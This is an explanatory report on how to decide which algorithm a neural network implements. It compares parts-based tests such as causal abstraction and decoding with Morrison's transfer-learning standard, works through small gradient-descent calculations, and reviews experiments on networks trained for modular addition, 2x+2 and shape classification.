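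According to Zhong and colleagues, the standard network then added the two angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock, and they call the other network's method the Pizza. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two positions, which lies inside the circle, and works out which slice of the circle contains it.

An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The midpoint between 2 and 4 lies towards 3 o'clock, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5, though it is nearer the centre. The midpoint between 8 and 10 lies towards 9 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 6 on a clock, and their midpoints fall on the line from 3 to 9. Every other sum has its own line through the centre. The method's weakness is that opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, all have their midpoint at the centre, where the lines cross. No two numbers are exactly opposite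 modulo 59, but some pairs come close.

The two methods therefore give different scores to a possible answer c. With w for the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary hidden units compute easily.

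The evidence fitted this difference. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the network without attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every answer wrong for certain distances between the inputs. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, because different circles fail at different distances. The standard network still scored 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the distance. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores of the network without attention, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who saw only the two networks' answers would have had no reason to suspect these differences.

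Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute the conclusion. They downloaded the two trained networks and examined whole groups of hidden units that respond to the same frequency, rather than single units. In both networks, the inputs to such a group formed a filled disc, the pattern of the Pizza's midpoints, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The groups also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the Pizza. An analysis of 703 trained networks gave the same result. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in networks like these.

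If they are right, the networks do not add angles the way Nanda and colleagues thought. The later stages of that account may still be correct, since both sides find that the networks end up arranging the sums round a circle or a ring. They disagree about how the networks produce that arrangement. Measurements of internal parts can settle this, which counts in favour of the parts-based standard.

Measurements cannot settle how different two mechanisms must be to count as two algorithms. One kind of network in the 2025 study received the two positions side by side instead of adding them, and its hidden units formed a four-dimensional doughnut shape rather than a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still assign it to the same family, because the doughnut can be flattened into the disc. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* goes further, treating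 the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one abstract algorithm, in which the network combines several partial clues about the answer. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The paper compares the two versions to programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently. The number of algorithms depends partly on the purpose of counting them, as Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich would expect.

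### Changing a parameter instead of a value

The Clock and the Pizza give different scores, so an experiment can tell them apart. Distinguishing 2x+2 from 2(x+1) is harder. The following calculation is original to this report, not taken from Morrison's papers or the work on causal abstraction.

Each algorithm computes its output from one intermediate value, which is 2x in the first and x+1 in the second. If that value is replaced with the one computed from another input, x′, both algorithms output 2x′+2, so the interchange test cannot distinguish them.

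A better mapping wouldn't show whether the network doubles x and then adds 2, or adds 1 and then doubles. Halving 2x and adding 1 gives x+1, so any part of the network that encodes one of these intermediate values also encodes the other. The same conversion turns any successful mapping for 2x+2 into a successful one for 2(x+1). Setting the intermediate value to a number that no input produces wouldn't help either, because the conversion works for every number.

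Changing the fixed numbers in the algorithms does separate them.

| Change | 2x+2 becomes | 2(x+1) becomes | Outputs for x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2x+2 | 2(x+1) | 10 and 10 |
| Intermediate value from the input 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Addend changed to 3 | 2x+3 | 2(x+3) | 11 and 14 |
| Multiplier changed to 3 | 3x+2 | 3(x+1) | 14 and 15 |

Interchange interventions miss this difference because they use only values that occur on some actual input, and the addend is the same on every input. But the general theory of causal abstraction allows other interventions too. Geiger, Harding and Icard include operations that replace the rule for computing a variable, such as changing an addend. Morrison and colleagues also count features of a network's weights as parts. So the parts that matter may include adjustable parameters as well as activations.

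The simplest network, wx+b with w and b both equal to 2, shows how this would work. For the input 4, raising b to 3 gives 11, and raising w to 3 instead gives 14. Both results match what 2x+2 gives when its addend or multiplier is changed in the same way. The test is harder to apply in larger networks, because many weights and offsets together produce the output and no single one is the addend.

Even in the simplest network, though, someone can redescribe the parameters. Suppose the multiplier is w but the addend is b/w, which is 1. To change the multiplier to 3 and keep the addend at 1, the experimenter now has to set both w and b to 3. The network then computes 3x+3, which is 3(x+1), so 2(x+1) passes as well. The triviality problem therefore also arises for parameters. Someone who prefers 2x+2 needs a reason to treat w and b as the real parts, rather than w and b/w. One possible reason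 is that training adjusts w and b, not their ratio, but that reason depends on how the network learns.

### Which mappings to allow

The most popular restriction permits only linear mappings. A reasonable motive for this is that each unit in a network starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use information that a linear mapping can extract. The restriction also excludes the suspicious circuit for Premack's task, because no weighted sum of D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> shows whether they are equal. It also gave more believable results in the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, where linear mappings for the largest Pythia model came close to perfect agreement only at the end of training, roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear view, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal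 argument.

Ease of use is a matter of degree, however, and a network's later layers can decode information that a linear mapping cannot. A strict linearity rule would exclude the symbol-repeating recurrent networks, whose codes are not linear. Some neuroscientists likewise find linear mappings too restrictive, while others find them too permissive. Still, Geiger, Harding and Icard note that nobody has yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, so the rule may be an adequate working assumption for those models.

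Requiring linearity also doesn't guarantee a single algorithm, though it does rule out some absurd attributions. Converting between 2x and x+1 is about as simple as a conversion can be, and the XOR network supported two algorithms without any rotation.

Another option is to allow complex mappings but penalise their complexity. Researchers have tried this with decoding, where a powerful decoder can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the network. They limited how much a decoder could memorise, or measured how much each increase in complexity improved accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never resolved, and they see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity in causal abstraction. Some philosophers would instead restrict mappings to "natural" parts, or to parts that count as representations on independent grounds. Either restriction might be principled,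 but someone would first have to explain naturalness or representation without relying on the algorithm that the parts supposedly implement.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm under any mapping for which the interventions match. If the aim is to control one network on one fixed set of inputs, they find it hard to see what more anyone could demand. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. Researchers usually want to know what a system will do in cases they have not tested, and a good explanation should help predict that.

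Their example is a child who can do Premack's task with shapes and faces. If she judges each pair and then compares the judgments, she should also be able to do it with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, the original explanation overstated what she was doing. A mapping should also work on new cases, and the non-linear mappings for the mango sentences did not. When Sutter and colleagues learned a mapping with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low, so we learn little about the model from it.

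This is the most principled of the restrictions, because it follows from what explanations are for rather than from a guess about how networks store information. But it makes the best attribution depend on which predictions somebody wants, so researchers with different interests could reasonably favour different algorithms for the same network. The internal parts also no longer determine the algorithm by themselves, since two mappings can both pass every intervention test and differ only in how well they extend to new cases.

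Predicting a network's answers to new inputs cannot separate 2x+2 from 2(x+1), but predicting what happens when the network changes might. Geiger, Harding and Icard include the effects of fine-tuning among the things researchers want to predict, and they say that predicting those effects requires understanding how the system learns. But they want a definition of implementation that leaves learning out. In their view, facts about learning help determine which of many true attributions is worth giving, whereas in Morrison's 2024 view, such facts determine which attribution is true.

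## The transfer-learning standard

In 2024 Morrison called his proposal the "learning aptitude definition". Under this definition, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on how many learning events it needs to learn other input-output mappings. His abstract doesn't define a learning event, but the term most naturally means one correction of the weights in response to feedback. If so, a network keeps its algorithm when moved to a faster computer, because it still needs the same number of corrections.

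Psychologists and machine-learning researchers already knew that a new task takes less time to learn when the learner can reuse something from an old one, as when a badminton player takes up tennis. They mostly wanted to help people and networks learn faster. Morrison uses the same observation to define what it means for a neural network to implement an algorithm.

### Counting changes

Suppose an experimenter makes two copies of Morrison's example network after it has learned 2x+2. She fine-tunes one copy to output 6, 10, 14 and 18, which is 4x+2, and the other to output 8, 12, 16 and 20, which is 4x+4. Morrison predicts which copy will learn faster by counting the changes each algorithm would need.

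| What the network implements | Changes to reach 4x+2 | Changes to reach 4x+4 | Faster task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x+2 | One: multiplier from 2 to 4 | Two: multiplier from 2 to 4, addend from 2 to 4 | 4x+2 |
| 2(x+1) | Two: multiplier from 2 to 4, addend from 1 to ½ | One: multiplier from 2 to 4 | 4x+4 |
| A memorised table | Four: every output | Four: every output | Neither |

The order reverses between the first two rows because 4x+2 is 4(x+½) when the addition comes first, so the network has to change its addend to keep the final "+2". (Both papers contain misprints here. The 2024 abstract gives the last output of 4x+4 as 18, and the text of the 2025 paper by Morrison and colleagues drops the brackets from 4(x+1) and 4(x+½), although its figure includes them.)

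On this account, a new task can distinguish 2x+2 from 2(x+1), even though no test input can. If a network learns 4x+4 faster, Morrison concludes that it does not implement 2x+2, but only that it "might" implement 2(x+1). In the later paper, the question is likewise whether a network's algorithm is "more like" one or the other. This caution makes sense because a third algorithm could also make 4x+4 the easier task.

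### Knobs that nobody can find

Morrison pictures an algorithm's parameters, such as the multiplier and the addend, as knobs inside the network. Learning a new mapping means turning the relevant knobs, and the more they need turning, the longer it takes. He thinks this is a higher-level description of the same learning that an engineer would describe in terms of weights. At the lower level, learning speed depends on the network's architecture and on how feedback changes its weights, while at the higher level it depends on the number of adjustments to the algorithm.

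Unlike the knobs on a radio, these are hard to find. Morrison says that they emerge from the complicated process that adjusts all the weights, but are no less real for that. In a handcrafted network with only two weights, an observer can watch the weights move and understand what each movement does, but Morrison and colleagues report that in even slightly larger networks the movements have no obvious interpretation.

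Morrison compares the abstract study of brains to thermodynamics and economics on his research page, *John Ross Morrison, PhD*. Physicists can explain a gas's behavior by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule, and economists can discuss inflation without following each shopper. Similarly, a network could perhaps implement multiplication even if no particular part of it is a multiplier.

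The comparison to temperature helps Morrison less than it seems to. A gas's temperature isn't located in any particular molecule, but physicists can calculate it from how the molecules move. If knobs were like temperature, someone with the right formula could find them, and they would count as parts under the broad definition that Morrison and colleagues use. Morrison's standard differs from the parts-based standard only if knobs can exist even when no one could identify them by applying a formula to the network's present weights and activity. Such knobs could be patterns in how the weights change during training, which depend on the learning rule as well as on the weights.

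The transfer-learning standard may also make explanations circular. Suppose someone asks why a network learned 4x+2 quickly, and the answer is that it implements 2x+2. If implementing 2x+2 just means learning such tasks quickly, the answer seems to repeat the fact it was meant to explain. Morrison can reply that the attribution covers many tasks at once. A network's learning speeds on 4x+2 and 4x+4 lead us to expect a similar difference in speed between 20x+2 and 20x+20, and that expectation could turn out to be wrong. The attribution is therefore informative about learning, but it doesn't show that the algorithm causes the network's present answers, which is what defenders of the parts-based standard wanted from an explanation.

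### Why the prediction holds with two parameters

Neither of Morrison's papers derives the change-counting prediction from the mathematics of training. One can do so by hand for a model with only two adjustable numbers. The calculation below does this, using the range of inputs from the 2025 experiment, −50 to 50.

Suppose one model computes y = wx + c, starting with w = 2 and c = 2, and another computes y = a(x + b), starting with a = 2 and b = 1. Both start with the same outputs, but they have different adjustable parameters, which in this example are visible in the formulas.

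If the new task is px+q, the mean squared error of the first model is

833(w−p)² + (c−q)².

The number 833 is the mean of x² when x is spread evenly from −50 to 50. It appears because a mistake in w is multiplied by x, so it has a large effect on most outputs, while a mistake in c shifts every output by the same small amount. The two mistakes don't interact, because positive and negative inputs cancel.

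Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to how steeply the error falls. With a step size of 0.0003, each step removes half of the remaining mistake in w but only 0.06% of the remaining mistake in c. A much larger step size would not help, because above about 0.0012 each step would overshoot the correct value of w and land farther from it than before, and the error would grow.

Course notes from Willamette University describe the same difficulty for a model whose input is a car's weight, which averages over 3,000 pounds. If the model's single weight is off by 0.001, the output is off by about 3, and the correction to the weight is 9,000 times the step size. To keep that correction smaller than 0.001, the step size has to be below about one nine-millionth.

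The second model's error is 833(a−p)² + (ab−q)². Its slope also settles within a few steps, and b then has to change until ab reaches q. The next table gives the number of steps each model needs to bring its mean squared error below 0.05, the limit Morrison and colleagues used to decide whether a network had learned its first task.

| New task | Changes from 2x+2 | Steps for wx+c | Changes from 2(x+1) | Steps for a(x+b) |
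|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x+2 | 1 | 9 | 2 | about 230 |
| 4x+4 | 2 | about 3,650 | 1 | 9 |
| 2x+4 | 1 | about 3,650 | 1 | about 910 |

The first two rows confirm Morrison's prediction. Starting from 2x+2, the model wx+c learns 4x+2 faster than 4x+4, because 4x+2 requires changing only w, while 4x+4 also requires changing c. The model a(x+b) learns 4x+4 faster, because raising a from 2 to 4 also doubles the constant, which turns 2x+2 into 4x+4. To learn 4x+2, it must also change b.

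The last row shows that the number of changes does not determine the speed. The task 2x+4 takes one change from either algorithm, but wx+c needs about 400 times as many steps for it as for 4x+2, which also takes wx+c one change. For a(x+b), the one change for 2x+4 takes about four times as long as the two changes for 4x+2. Morrison's prediction works for 4x+2 and 4x+4 because both tasks need the same quick change of slope and differ only in whether a slow parameter must also change.

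Gradient descent turns all the knobs at once, not in succession as the image suggests, so two changes need not take longer than one. *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces* treats the general case, in which learning time depends on how sharply the error curves in different directions. If the curvature is the same in every direction, a single step of the right size reaches the solution, although the paper adds that networks rarely have such symmetry. The model wx+c would have equal curvature if its inputs ran from about −1.7 to 1.7, because the mean of x² would then be about 1. It could learn either 4x+2 or 4x+4 in one step, so neither task would take fewer learning events.

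The two models can compute the same straight lines, except horizontal ones, because wx+c is a(x+b) with a = w and b = c/w. They learn at different speeds because gradient descent depends on which numbers it adjusts. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) explains that rewriting a model's parameters in this way can change how ordinary gradient descent behaves. Natural gradient descent, which measures a step by its effect on the outputs, is nearly unaffected. With it, the two models would learn at nearly the same speeds, and we could no longer tell from their transfer profiles which pair of numbers each one stores.

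This gives Morrison a principled answer to someone who redescribes w and c as w and c/w, because learning speed shows which pair gradient descent adjusts. But the calculation covers only models whose knobs are their actual parameters, so searching for internal parts would lead to the same conclusion. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network with 101 weights behaves as if it had one of these pairs of knobs.

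### Candidates, tasks and speed

Experimenters can use learning speeds only to choose among algorithms that somebody has proposed. To choose between 2x+2 and 2(x+1), they also need tasks for which the two candidates make different predictions, and there are few of these. Any task of the form 2x+q takes one change from either candidate if q is not 2. Nearly all others, such as 4x+3, take two changes from either. Apart from horizontal lines, the counts differ only for tasks of the form mx+2, which take fewer changes from 2x+2, and tasks of the form mx+m, which take fewer from 2(x+1). Morrison and colleagues chose six pairs of tasks from these two families, ranging from 4x+2 and 4x+4 to 20x+2 and 20x+20.

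An experimenter may choose whichever tasks are most revealing. But if learning speeds determine which algorithm a network implements, the definition has to specify which tasks count and why, because the speeds might support 2x+2 on one set of tasks and 2(x+1) on another.

The standard also needs a definition of learning faster. Morrison and colleagues compare the errors after each batch, the small group of examples used for one correction, during the first pass through the data. They say a network learns one task faster than another if its error on that task is lower for more than 60% of batches, excluding batches after both errors have settled. This measure differs somewhat from the 2024 definition, which counts learning events. For the model wx+c, the errors on 4x+2 and 4x+4 are about 833 and 837 after one step, a difference of half a percent, although one task eventually takes 400 times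 as many steps. A network could also start with lower errors on one task and still take longer to finish learning it.

The memorised table shows why such details matter. Reaching 4x+2 from the original outputs means raising the table's four entries by 2, 4, 6 and 8, while reaching 4x+4 means raising them by 4, 6, 8 and 10. If every correction removes the same fraction of each entry's error, the mean squared error for 4x+4 will stay 1.8 times as high as for 4x+2. Comparing the errors would then lead to the conclusion that the network implements 2x+2, even though it had only memorised four answers. Over the range from −50 to 50, the errors would differ by only about 0.1%, so the wider range largely removes this bias.

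### A distance between algorithms

Morrison and colleagues (2025) refer to the "number and magnitude" of changes, so they don't rely on a count alone. They don't say how to combine the two. Changing an addend from 1 to ½ is a smaller change than changing it from 2 to 4, but their paper gives no way to tell whether one large change outweighs two small ones. They say they are developing a general framework for measuring distances between algorithms.

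Such a framework would have to deal with the fact that the count depends on how one writes an algorithm. A network could double its input and add 2 while storing a single number, k, as both the multiplier and the addend. For the input 4, it computes 8 and then 10, as 2x+2 does. Changing k to 4 makes it compute 4x+4, but it cannot compute 4x+2 unless it stores two separate numbers. So although its steps and intermediate value match those of 2x+2, it adapts more easily to 4x+4, the task that Morrison associates with 2(x+1).

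Counting changes therefore requires a list of the adjustable numbers as well as a list of the steps. A defender of the standard could accept this and treat kx+k as another candidate. More tasks would then help to separate the candidates. For example, changing one number in 2(x+1) can produce 2x+4, but no value of k makes kx+k equal 2x+4.

The same problem arises when a change replaces an operation instead of a number. Blass and colleagues consider a version of Euclid's algorithm that replaces the remainder with the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller one. Given 48 and 18, this version computes 6 (the distance from 48 to 54) and then 0, whereas the textbook version computes 12, 6 and then 0. The programs differ in one operation, but on some inputs every intermediate state is different. Mathematicians still call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

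Small changes can also add up. One variant of quicksort uses the median of three items from the list as its dividing item. Using five items instead of three, or seven instead of five, seems to give the same algorithm. But if the sample keeps growing until it includes the whole list, finding the median is practically as hard as sorting the list. Blass and colleagues think people would be much less likely to call the result quicksort.

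The level of description also matters. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. If it represents numbers as rows of strokes, its most natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction. The division and subtraction versions of Euclid's algorithm then become the same program.

In *A metric on programs computing the same function*, Doubrovinski (2025) proposes a distance that depends less on notation. It uses transformations that turn any program into one that computes the same function. A transformation's complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that carries it out. Any number of these transformations can form a chain from one program to another. Each chain is scored by its most complex transformation, and the distance between the two programs is the lowest score of any chain connecting them.

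One objection is that tiny edits could connect any two programs for the same function. Someone could copy the second program into the first as an inactive comment, one character at a time, and then flip a switch that activates the comment and deactivates the original. Doubrovinski replies that flipping the switch preserves the function only when the comment computes the same function as the original, and no general procedure can check whether it does.

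An experimenter could not use this distance. Doubrovinski defines it only up to an additive constant, which could easily exceed any difference between programs as short as 2x+2 and 2(x+1). Doubrovinski also proves that no computer program could estimate the distance even roughly for functions defined on infinitely many inputs. And the distance only compares programs that compute the same function, whereas Morrison needs the distance from 2x+2 to 4x+2, which are different functions.

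Machine-learning researchers have defined distances between tasks. In *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks*, Gao and Chaudhari (2020) gradually turn one task into another while a classifier adjusts its weights to match, and measure the length of the shortest path the weights can take. On several sets of images, this distance correlated strongly with the difficulty of fine-tuning. Morrison's standard requires this kind of link between distance and learning, but a distance between tasks alone cannot distinguish 2x+2 from 2(x+1), because both solve the same task.

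*The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) defines an asymmetric distance between tasks, because learning a simple task after a complex one is easier than learning the complex one after the simple one. A distance between algorithms probably needs to be asymmetric too. Going from 2(x+1) to 4(x+½) takes two changes in either direction, but the model a(x+b) needs about 230 training steps in one direction and about 620 in the other, because b affects the output less when a is small.

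Morrison could choose whichever distance best predicts learning speeds across many networks and tasks, rather than look for one correct distance. That would fit the view of Blass and colleagues that whether two algorithms are the same depends on the purpose. The 2024 definition would remain incomplete until someone found that distance by experiment.

### Systems that cannot learn

Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot attribute an algorithm to a network that cannot learn. If the network responsible for low-level vision is fixed, for instance, researchers would need another approach to identify its algorithm.

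This limitation is ordinary for a method but a serious problem for a definition. If learning speed makes it true that a network implements an algorithm, then a network that cannot learn does not implement one. But if an engineer freezes all the weights of a trained network, it gives the same answers as before and its units pass on the same numbers, so it would be odd if it had stopped implementing its algorithm. Marr explained what an algorithm is using a cash register, which never learns. Morrison could accept that implementation is something different in a cash register, because he offers his definition only for neural networks, but he could not say the same of the frozen network, which is still a neural network.

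Morrison could instead appeal to how quickly the frozen network would learn if someone unfroze it, just as a glass in a padded box is still fragile. This works when there is an obvious learning rule to restore, but for a visual system that never had one, the answer would depend on which rule we imagined adding. Morrison accepts that a network's algorithm depends on its learning rule and training data, and says in the 2024 abstract that a longer paper defends these consequences. That paper, also called "Algorithms for neural networks", was still unpublished in 2025, and there seem to be no published replies to the proposal. In the abstract for a December 2025 talk, Morrison and colleagues again present transfer learning as a method for identifying algorithms. Using it as a method does not commit them to the stronger claim.

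Morrison and colleagues also suggest that the largest language models might need too much fine-tuning data for the method to be practical. This would prevent researchers from finding out which algorithm such a model implements. On the 2024 definition, there could still be a fact about it, since the model could learn some new tasks faster than others whether or not anyone fine-tuned it to check.

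## Three experiments comparing the standards

Small networks are quick to fine-tune, so Morrison tested his proposal on them first. In 2024, he trained two networks on 2x+2 from different random starting weights and fine-tuned both on pairs of tasks such as 4x+2 and 4x+4. One network learned tasks like 4x+2 faster, and the other learned tasks like 4x+4 faster. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 networks and added two experiments with images. In each experiment, they also checked whether standard tests of a network's answers or its internal parts would sort the networks into the same groups as fine-tuning did.

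### A hundred networks that compute 2x+2

All 100 networks had the 1-8-4-8-1 shape described earlier and learned 2x+2 for inputs from −50 to 50. If a network failed to learn this, Morrison and colleagues gave it new random weights and trained it again. They then fine-tuned every network on six pairs of tasks, mx+2 and mx+m, with m equal to 4, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 20. Learning mx+2 faster than mx+m counts as evidence that a network implements 2x+2, and the reverse counts as evidence that it implements 2(x+1).

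Two rules kept small differences from deciding the result. Under the 60% rule described earlier, a split of 22 batches to 18 favours neither task in a pair. Under the five-of-six rule, a network is credited with an algorithm only if at least five of the six pairs favour it.

By these rules, 13 networks implement 2x+2, 54 implement 2(x+1), and 33 get no algorithm.

Morrison and colleagues compare this with chance. Six flips of a fair coin have 64 possible outcomes, and 14 contain at least five heads or at least five tails. If each pair were a coin flip, a network would get an algorithm 21.9% of the time, and the probability that 67 or more of the 100 networks would get one would be less than one in ten trillion.

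This calculation treats the six pairs as independent, but they are closely related. Whatever makes a network faster at 16x+16 than at 16x+2 will probably also make it faster at 20x+20 than at 20x+2. If a single coin flip decided all six pairs, every network would count as implementing an algorithm. The calculation rules out separate random fluctuations as the reason the comparisons agree, but it doesn't show which lasting difference makes them agree.

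A tendency for one kind of task to be easier for all the networks would not explain the results either. If the comparisons were independent, each would have to favour 2(x+1) about 75% of the time to put 54 networks in that group, and 2x+2 about 52% of the time to put 13 in the other. These rates add up to more than 100%, so the networks must differ from one another.

Morrison and colleagues also added two pairs, with m equal to 32 and 64, and repeated the classification for all 28 ways of choosing six pairs from the eight. The average agreement was about 0.85, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. This is weaker support than it seems, because any two sets of six share at least four pairs. Deciding each comparison by coin flip would give an average agreement of about 0.80 if a network left without an algorithm both times counts as agreement. If only networks with an algorithm count, coin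 flips would give about 0.54, and 0.85 would be stronger support. Morrison and colleagues don't specify which method they used.

### What the standard tests could have found

The networks' answers did not show which group each network belonged to. Trained networks only approximate 2x+2, so their small errors could have differed between the groups. Morrison and colleagues measured performance on the original inputs and on two ranges the networks had never seen, 50 to 150 and 500 to 600. None of the three measures correlated significantly with the assigned algorithm (p-values between 0.22 and 0.27). Classifiers used to predict the algorithm from performance chose 2(x+1) for every network, which was right 54% of the time.

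A linear decoder could perfectly recover both x+1 and 2x from all three hidden layers of the networks, but this did not show which algorithm they used. A linear decoder can multiply a number and add a constant, so it can turn x into x+1 or 2x by itself. It could equally recover 7x−3, which is not a step in either algorithm. Every layer has to preserve x in some form for the network to output 2x+2, so the decoder would have succeeded whichever algorithm the network used. Morrison and colleagues make much the same point and conclude that decoding alone cannot identify an algorithm, at least on linear tasks.

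RSA had a similar problem. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the values of x+1 are 2, 3 and 4, and the distances between them are 1, 1 and 2. The values of 2x are 2, 4 and 6, with distances of 2, 2 and 4. These distances are all doubled but have the same pattern, and a network can store either quantity at any scale. Morrison and colleagues compared the distances in five ways and found that networks in the same group were not significantly more alike than networks in different groups. Predicting a network's group from the networks most similar to it gave average accuracies between 0.65 and 0.74, against a baseline of 0.70. RSA could easily have given this result even if some of the networks computed x+1 and the others computed 2x.

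Comparing weights was a fairer test. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so Morrison and colleagues searched for the order that made each pair of networks most similar. Networks in the same group had slightly more similar weights, but the difference was too small to predict a network's group reliably. They add that even a clear split into two groups, by weights or by RSA, would not show which group used which algorithm.

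They also trained a linear classifier to predict a network's group from its 101 parameters, with "neither" as a third answer. They trained it on 80 networks, tested it on the other 20, and tried 100 different splits. The best accuracy was 0.65 and the next best was 0.55. More complex classifiers also reached at most 0.65. Always answering 2(x+1) would average 0.54 and beat 0.65 by luck in roughly nine splits out of 100, so the classifiers seem to have learned nothing useful.

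The classifiers had little chance of learning anything, because they saw only 80 examples and reordering the hidden units gives about 39 billion ways to write down the same network. Yet the weights must largely determine how fast each network learned, since the networks had the same architecture, learning rule and tasks, and the only other source of variation was randomness during fine-tuning. Morrison and colleagues claim only that the difference between the networks is "not easily discoverable" from the weights, and they acknowledge that more networks might improve the classifier.

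### Same answers at a different scale

A lasting difference in learning speed need not come from a difference in algorithm. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) derived exact learning curves for a class of two-layer linear networks. They showed that networks whose weights have the same overall size can learn in very different ways, depending on how that size is divided between the layers.

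This matters because weights can be made larger in one layer and smaller in another without changing the network's outputs. Braun and colleagues explain that multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and offset by 4, then dividing its outgoing weights by 4, leaves every output the same. This works for the kind of unit in the algebra networks.

A calculation that does not come from any of these papers shows how this could affect the transfer test. Suppose a model computes h = ux+b and then outputs vh. It starts with u = 1, b = 1 and v = 2, so it adds 1 to x and doubles the sum. A second model has u = 4, b = 4 and v = ½, so it computes h = 4x+4 and halves it. Both models output 2x+2, and h is the same quantity in both but in different units, like a length in feet or inches.

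As in the earlier calculation, gradient descent corrects the slope long before the constant. It can increase the slope by raising u or v, and it mostly raises whichever is smaller. Raising v also increases the model's constant, vb, while raising u does not. The table shows the constant when the slope becomes correct, assuming small training steps.

| Model | Constant when slope reaches 4 | Constant when slope reaches 10 | Constant when slope reaches 20 |
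|---|---|---|---|
| x+1, then doubled | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 4x+4, then halved | 3.9 | 8.8 | 14.8 |

In the first model, the constant stays closer to 2, so the model learns 4x+2, 10x+2 and 20x+2 faster. In the second, the constant ends up closer to 4, 10 and 20 respectively, so the model learns 4x+4, 10x+10 and 20x+20 faster. Each model also learns the same type of function faster in the other three pairs. By the five-of-six rule, the first model would implement 2x+2 and the second would implement 2(x+1), although the two models differ only in the scale of h.

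Random starting weights vary in scale, so something like this could explain part of the split between 13 and 54 networks. The 33 networks with no assigned algorithm could then be intermediate cases. Nobody has reported whether this happens in the real networks, but an experimenter could test whether the assigned algorithm depends on scale by rescaling the units of a trained network and repeating the fine-tuning.

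Another test would be to fine-tune the networks on 4x+q for many values of q. If learning speed depends on the number of changes to an algorithm, 4x+2 or 4x+4 should be distinctly easier than tasks with nearby values of q. If the constant instead drifts as the slope rises, the easiest task could be 4x+2.4 or 4x+3.1. The published experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it used only tasks of the form mx+2 and mx+m.

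### Joint and separate shape detectors

The second experiment used 100,000 computer-generated pictures of squares, circles, ellipses and capsules. Morrison and colleagues gave two of the shapes the value 1 and the other two the value −1. The object's colour, the background colour and the object's area also had values from −1 to 1. A picture's correct label was 1 if

shape × (object colour + background colour + area) > 0

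and 0 otherwise. Suppose squares and circles have the value 1. A square with an object colour of 0.5, a background of −0.2 and an area of 0.4 gives 0.7, so its label is 1. An ellipse with the same colours and area gives −0.7, so its label is 0.

There are six ways to choose which two shapes have the value 1. For each choice, Morrison and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks (60 in all), which process a picture by passing small filters over it. A network could find a shape's value in two ways that fit the same labels. If squares and circles have the value 1, it could use a joint detector to recognise "square or circle" as a single category and give that category the value 1, or use separate detectors to recognise squares and circles individually and give each the value 1.

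The fine-tuning tasks changed the labels in two ways. Some reversed the sign of one or more of object colour, background colour and area. Others regrouped the shapes, for instance putting squares with ellipses. A network with a joint detector should learn a new grouping slowly because it must first learn to tell squares from circles. A network with separate detectors can already do this and only has to give some of the shapes new values. Morrison and colleagues therefore compared how quickly each network learned a new grouping with how quickly it learned the other tasks. They classified 29 networks as having joint detectors and 24 as having separate detectors, leaving seven unclassified.

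The third experiment used an existing set of pictures of spheres, cylinders, cubes and doughnut shapes in coloured rooms. The rule for the labels was no longer linear:

shape × (object colour × background colour + floor colour × area) > 0.

An experiment using the same kind of network and the same procedure found joint detectors in 20 networks and separate detectors in 36. The other four received no attribution.

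*Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm* (Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, 2025) describes a related experiment with ellipses that varied in area, colour and circularity. Some networks seemed to detect area and circularity independently, and others jointly. Standard analyses of the networks' parts again did not reveal the difference. The researchers have also begun to apply the method to more naturalistic images.

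These attributions are less secure than those in the algebra experiment because Morrison and colleagues report no threshold, chance calculation or cross-validation for the image experiments. Their prediction also doesn't follow directly from counting changes, since moving circles to one group and ellipses to the other changes two values, while reversing the sign of the area changes only one. The prediction also requires assuming that giving a shape a new value is easier than the other changes.

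The line between joint and separate also depends on the choice of comparison tasks. In the third experiment, for example, one listed task reverses the signs of both the object colour and the background colour. The two reversals cancel when the colours are multiplied, so the labels stay the same and the network has nothing new to learn.

A more serious problem is that the networks had learned different groupings. A network that learned to put circles with ellipses must separate two similar shapes to learn a new grouping, which is harder than separating circles from squares. Some networks may therefore have seemed to use joint detectors only because of the shapes they had to separate. The paper does not break down its results by grouping, so readers cannot tell how much this matters.

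### Were the parts missing?

As in the algebra experiment, standard tests failed to detect the difference between joint and separate detectors. Morrison and colleagues found no significant correlation with performance and no significant difference in RSA, and the weights again differed only slightly. Decoders also did not identify individual shapes significantly better in one group than in the other.

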